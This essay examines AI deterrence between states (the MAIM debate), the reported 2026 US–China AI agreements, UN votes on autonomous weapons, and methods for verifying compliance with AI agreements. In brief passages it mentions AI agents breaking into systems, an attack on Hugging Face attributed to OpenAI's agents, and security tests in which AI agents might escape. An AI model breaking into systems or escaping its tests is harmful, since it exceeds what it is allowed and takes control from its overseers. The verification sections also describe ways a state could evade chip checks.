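Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state that gives up its project is certain to lose it, but if it continues, it loses the project only if the sabotage succeeds. If sabotage had, for example, a 70 per cent chance of success, the state would still have a 30 per cent chance of building superintelligence by continuing, and none if it stopped. The threat deters such a state only if it would lose more than the project itself by defying the threat.

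The higher rungs of the escalation ladder would also punish the rival, for example through attacks on other industries or military bases. But Abecassis warns that such punishment is more likely to lead to uncontrolled war than attacks limited to the AI project are. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid an attack.

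### Being believed

An American president might not believe a Chinese threat to bomb data centres in the United States, because carrying it out could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney think even a cyberattack might be too risky for China, citing the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Governments also see AI training as normal and missile strikes on companies as outrageous.

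Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as governments come to understand the stakes, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of the threat as coercive, because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor and sabotage as self-defence. The state under attack is unlikely to agree, and its view will determine whether it retaliates.

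Delaney later put rough numbers on the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage. If both hold, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance of all three, though the figures are one researcher's judgements.

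### Why poor detection does the most damage

A state's threat to attack fails if it lacks the means or the will to carry it out. Poor information may also lead it to attack the wrong target. Arnold imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and sabotages it. He also describes the opposite error, in which American agencies overlook a new model design and China takes a decisive lead.

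Mistaken attacks also weaken the threat against real projects, because a rival has less reason to hold back if it may be attacked anyway. Suppose a state recognises 80 per cent of real bids for superintelligence, mistakes 5 per cent of innocent projects for such bids, and sabotages everything it suspects. Holding back then lowers a rival's risk of attack by 75 percentage points. If the state recognises only 40 per cent of real bids and suspects 30 per cent of innocent projects, holding back lowers the risk by only 10 points. Better weapons or greater resolve can't raise that figure above 10, but they can make mistaken attacks more destructive.

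The evidence may also be too weak to justify a strike. In the earlier warning example, even two strong, independent signs didn't make a covert programme probable enough to justify one. A government could wait for more evidence, but Arnold points out that it might fear losing its chance to act. If each side expects the other to attack on suspicion, both have a reason to attack early.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM didn't create the problem. They are right that governments could attack on bad information even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But their reply doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter a project that rival states can't detect.

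Their remedy is more transparency, which states could demand by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state must be able to tell whether its rival has crossed the line before it can make a convincing threat, and that requires the transparency it is demanding. Hendrycks and Khoja see it as a gradual process that starts with espionage and later adds inspections. That could work for large, known data centres, because espionage already reveals something about them, but it helps less with a project whose existence is secret.

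### When good security weakens the threat

MAIM also conflicts with protecting laboratories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. Delaney accepts that a government that wants MAIM to succeed should therefore not aim for RAND's highest security level. A laboratory that followed this advice would also leave its model weights where the states most able to use them could steal them.

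If laboratories improve their defences, the milder steps on the escalation ladder may stop working. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence might then depend on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A state would have no milder way to show its alarm.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI systems more resilient instead of keeping them vulnerable, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A government that thinks it can survive a rival's breakthrough or attack has less reason to strike first. This approach is compatible with strong laboratory security, but it offers little protection if superintelligence would let its first owner overwhelm everyone else.

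Abecassis would keep the threat of sabotage but draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe these more easily than a research team's progress. This would prevent or delay many peaceful uses of AI, which need the same chips and data centres.

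## Agreements between states and how compliance could be checked

A red line on advanced chips or large data centres works better if rivals have agreed on it and can check that nobody has crossed it. As of December 2026, no states are known to have agreed to limit advanced AI in this way. The United States and China have agreed to talk, to warn each other about accidents and, according to an American official, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

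### The American and Chinese agreements of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House didn't specify a starting date for the channel, which incidents would trigger a message, or what the message would contain.

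The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump made clear that he had not agreed to slow down or share technology, telling reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up."

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The Hugging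 Face attack illustrates why they would need the company reports. OpenAI took four days after the public disclosure to recognise that the agents were its own, and until then the US government would have had nothing to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone choosing a target. Under the second, a commander could approve an operation and leave every later decision to machines.

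No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement is therefore best described as a reported understanding, known mainly from one side.

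### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed that December by 164 votes to 6, with seven abstentions. In 2026, 163 states supported the resolution, according to the headline of *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for binding rules.

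In 2023, Russia was one of five states that voted in committee against the first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. It said the text would undermine the group of experts already discussing these weapons in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States wasn't one of the five, but in December 2025 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in opposing a broader resolution on military AI, which 167 states supported.

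The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists those votes and one on a demand for human control over nuclear command systems. The United States, Russia, Britain and France opposed that demand, even though the United States already had an understanding with China about decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government that votes against a resolution doesn't necessarily reject the principle behind it.

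General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, so campaigners had more hope for a November 2026 conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed in September on a text defining these weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, then proposed starting negotiations on rules.

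About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The conference agreed only to two more years of talks, which may not produce a binding text. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's reporting, says that some states considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, while Britain, France, Germany and others preferred a non-binding agreement. It describes Russia as obstructive and the American delegates as looking for a compromise. According to APR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), campaigners explained the opposition by saying that leading developers of AI weapons want fewer restrictions on building them.

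A UN inspection body for AI looks even less likely than a weapons treaty. In February, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing a scientific panel on AI, whose main job is to write reports. WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes an American diplomat as saying that her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies". A government that objects to such a panel is unlikely to admit UN inspectors to its data centres. China asked for restrictions and close cooperation at the Security Council in September, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), but a state can support global rules in general much more easily than it can let inspectors into a particular building.

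### Why proof of compliance can help an attacker

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) explains why rivals seldom limit their weapons even though an arms race costs both sides money. Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to know that it is complying, but what it sees may also help it win a war. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring would expose cheating without revealing enough to help an attacker, and in many rivalries no such level exists.

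One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The United Nations needed wide access to find hidden weapons, but Saddam Hussein feared that the same access would help the United States attack his government. His fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.

The table applies the trade-off to AI.

| Inspection | What it helps to prove | What it gives away |
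|---|---|---|
| Counting a data centre's chips | The site holds the declared number | Its layout, power supply and guards, which would help a saboteur |
| Reading the code of a training run | The run stays within an agreed limit | Research secrets that a rival could copy |
| Watching a weapon in a demonstration | It can wait for human approval | Some of its speed, range and sensors |
| Reading the weapon's software | This version always waits for approval | How it recognises targets, and so how to fool it |

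An inspection goes out of date faster for a weapon than for a data centre. A data centre's chips can't change much overnight, so a count of them stays useful for a while, but a drone can load different software minutes after the inspector leaves. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it on later visits. They couldn't tell from the fingerprint what the program does, so someone they trust would have to read the program at least once. They also couldn't tell from it what the drone runs between visits.

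One option is to build a device that examines the secret material and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. Both sides then have to trust the device, but the host may suspect that it leaks secrets, and the inspectors may suspect that the host has rigged it.

### Finding and counting the chips

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how the United States and China might check compliance with an AI agreement, assuming both governments are strongly committed to it. Each state would first declare its AI chips and their locations, and the other would compare that declaration with records from the few factories that make the chips.

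Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed it. The cameras matter because chips can be moved after a count. Smugglers have reportedly emptied "phantom data centres" after inspections.

Future chips could report their own location. Each chip would hold a secret digital key and use it to answer messages from servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if a message and its reply take no more than 10 milliseconds there and back, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The method reveals only a general area, which makes it more acceptable to a state that fears attack. But a cheat who extracted the key could put it in a decoy near the server and move the chip elsewhere,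 so the method needs chips that are harder to tamper with.

Even a very good count can leave a lot of computing unaccounted for. If inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of the 22 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, 220,000 would still be missing. A single project using those 220,000 could complete the 145-day training run in the earlier example in about 66 days.

### Checking what the chips do

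Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator keep a register of every job. Inspectors would verify as much of it as they can, and the operator would then show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Inspectors could check the register by repeating a random sample of the jobs and comparing the results. If 1 per cent of the entries were false, and repeating a job always exposed a false entry, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false entry. Inspectors wouldn't have to see the other jobs. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted to repeat the work without leaking it, and no such data centre exists.

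Another method limits the traffic between groups of chips. Large training runs normally need constant exchanges of data, whereas a finished model can answer questions with very little outside traffic. Suppose a group of 128 chips is allowed to send 10 megabits a second, which is enough for about 300,000 tokens of text a second. If the group were helping to train a model with 100 billion weights, one full exchange of updates at two bytes per weight would take almost two days, and training normally requires many thousands of exchanges. Scher and Thiergart think the limit would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access. Newer training methods that exchange less data would make the limit less effective.

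They also describe secure processors that sit beside the chips, take snapshots of their memory and check them against the declared job. A sealed case would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They estimate that one version could be ready in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. Judging a job by its power consumption alone would be less intrusive, but a cheating state could probably disguise the job.

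| Method | How ready it is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Ready | Anything the state leaves out |
| Inspections and chip counts | Ready, if the host allows access | Undeclared sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Location reports from chips | Needs better protection against tampering | Chips without the feature, and stolen keys |
| Limits on traffic between chips | Close to ready | Use of a finished model, and training that exchanges little data |
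| Repeating a sample of jobs | Needs a mutually trusted data centre | Undeclared chips |
| Secure processors beside chips | Needs development and testing | Undeclared chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready | Staff who don't know the purpose or are afraid to speak |
| National technical means | In use | Small or disguised sites, and most activity indoors |

The methods in the last two rows don't depend on an accurate declaration. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of claim, partly because earlier agreements have used them. Relying on interviews alone is risky, though, since most of Biopreparat's scientists believed the cover story. A state can use national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and interception) without permission, but they have the limits described for hidden data centres.

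Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining several methods so that one can catch what another misses. Of the six approaches they describe, one relies on security features inside chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, including whistleblowers. They warn that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it.

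If each of the six approaches had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it 1.6 per cent of the time. But the three technical approaches can fail together, because none of them works on chips that inspectors don't know about. At a site full of such chips, only the three approaches that rely on people could expose the violation, and all three would miss it 12.5 per cent of the time.

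The methods that are ready now also tend to reveal the most. An inspector who walks through a building sees far more than a sealed device would report. Scher and Thiergart note that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. The trade-off would therefore be worst in the agreements that states could check soonest. More discreet technology is still some way off. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues ranked secure hardware enclaves, which protect models and data while a chip processes them, fourth among the most important areas for further work.

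### Why use is harder to check than training

An agreement can limit training to a set number of operations. Inspectors can then check whether a site performed more than, for example, 10^26 operations, and a run of that size occupies many chips for weeks. Few militarily important uses of a finished model have a similar threshold, and military use looks much like civilian use from outside.

To verify that nobody is using a model for a forbidden purpose, inspectors have to know about every copy. When they check for forbidden training runs, they can ignore sites that are too small to matter, although distributed training makes this risky. But one copy running on a few chips may be enough for a cyberattack, and the weights fit on a disk. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest keeping the weights inside a highly secure data centre and monitoring it closely. This can't work for open-weight models,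 or for a model that someone has already copied.

Some methods for checking how states train AI don't work for checking how they use it. The traffic limit, for example, deliberately leaves room for text answers, and a targeting recommendation is text. A state could also have foreign evaluators test one model and then deploy another. Secure hardware could prove that the deployed model was the one tested, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Even if the models are the same, the deployed one may behave differently once the armed forces add their own instructions and data.

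The understanding Bessent described is a rule about use, one of the hardest kinds to check. An outsider might see a drone strike a target but couldn't tell whether an officer had approved the strike or how carefully. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A human would still be involved, so a government could claim to be complying.

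### Would inspectors find a hidden project in time?

A verification system only has to find a secret project early enough for other states to respond. If a project has a 5 per cent chance of discovery each month, its chance of staying undetected for 24 months is 0.95 to the power of 24, or 29 per cent. The table shows the chances for other durations and for a discovery rate of 1 per cent a month.

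| Project | Time it must stay hidden | Undetected at 5% a month | Undetected at 1% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example training run, in an existing data centre | 145 days | 78% | 95% |
| A two-year project | 24 months | 29% | 79% |
| A very large new data centre, then the training run | Just over 28 months | 23% | 75% |
| A project as long as the Manhattan Project, from its founding to the first test | 35 months | 17% | 70% |

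As with hidden data centres, a project that already has its chips and building is much harder to detect than one that starts with construction. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding the 145-day run before it ended, inspectors would need about a 38 per cent chance of detecting it each month. For the project that starts with construction, 8 per cent a month would be enough. This supports the case for tracking chips, because a state that must acquire them secretly has to hide its project for longer.

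Discovering a project near its end may leave other states too little time to respond. If they need six months to respond to a two-year project, they have to discover it within the first 18 months. The chance of doing so is 60 per cent, compared with 71 per cent over the full two years.

Nobody knows the real monthly chance of exposure, and it would probably be higher during construction. Biopreparat suggests that 5 per cent can be too optimistic. The network began work in the early 1970s, and its first important defector left in 1989. At 5 per cent a month, a programme would have about one chance in 10,000 of lasting 15 years without exposure. At 1 per cent, it would have about one in six. However, Western governments had suspicions before 1989, and people remember Biopreparat because it stayed hidden for so long, so it can't establish a typical rate.

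### Measures that need no inspection

States can reduce some dangers without admitting foreign inspectors by using confidence-building measures, which make a government's actions easier to interpret or a crisis easier to manage. A 1988 agreement, for example, requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack.

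States could give similar notice of large exercises with autonomous weapons, or of security tests in which AI agents might escape. They could also publish their rules on human approval, exchange methods for testing models, and promise not to use AI agents against nuclear command networks. States could do all of this without revealing their models' weights or code.

The incident channel belongs in this group. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that the dialogue could build confidence, but that the results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows. A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

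A state could also lie, reporting a deliberate attack as an accident, and the other side couldn't easily check. The other side would have more reason to believe the message if previous reports had turned out to be true, so there is some value in using the channel for minor incidents before a serious one occurs. The channel would do little to expose a secret programme, because a government hiding one has no reason to announce it.

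### Is verification feasible enough?

Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify compliance with many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, given strong political will and some cooperation from the countries they monitor. The narrow supply chain for chips and the precedents for inspections and interviews help. Verification can also deter a state from cheating without being certain to catch it.

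The same paper contains much of the case against relying on such checks. Most of its methods need years of research. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a violation requires, distributed training lets smaller sites work together, and a determined state would try to disguise its computing jobs. Vaynman and Volpe expect no effective controls on AI, because armed forces and the economy use it so widely. Scher and Thiergart also assume political will, which the diplomacy of 2026 has not produced.

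Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what verification has to achieve. Nobody can prove that no forbidden model exists anywhere. During the debate over the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet medium-range missiles, the American negotiator Paul Nitze used the more modest standard of detecting any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator its benefit. A few hidden missiles might not matter under that standard.

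How much a small hidden AI project would matter depends on how suddenly AI's military benefits arrive. If they come gradually, inspections that find the large projects may be enough. If a small lead could quickly become decisive, states would need far more intrusive checks, just when they would also have the most to lose by revealing their secrets.

Scher and Thiergart also acknowledge that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security preserved its lead. It could then regulate frontier AI through domestic law. That would spare American laboratories foreign inspections, but China would have no way to check what they were building.
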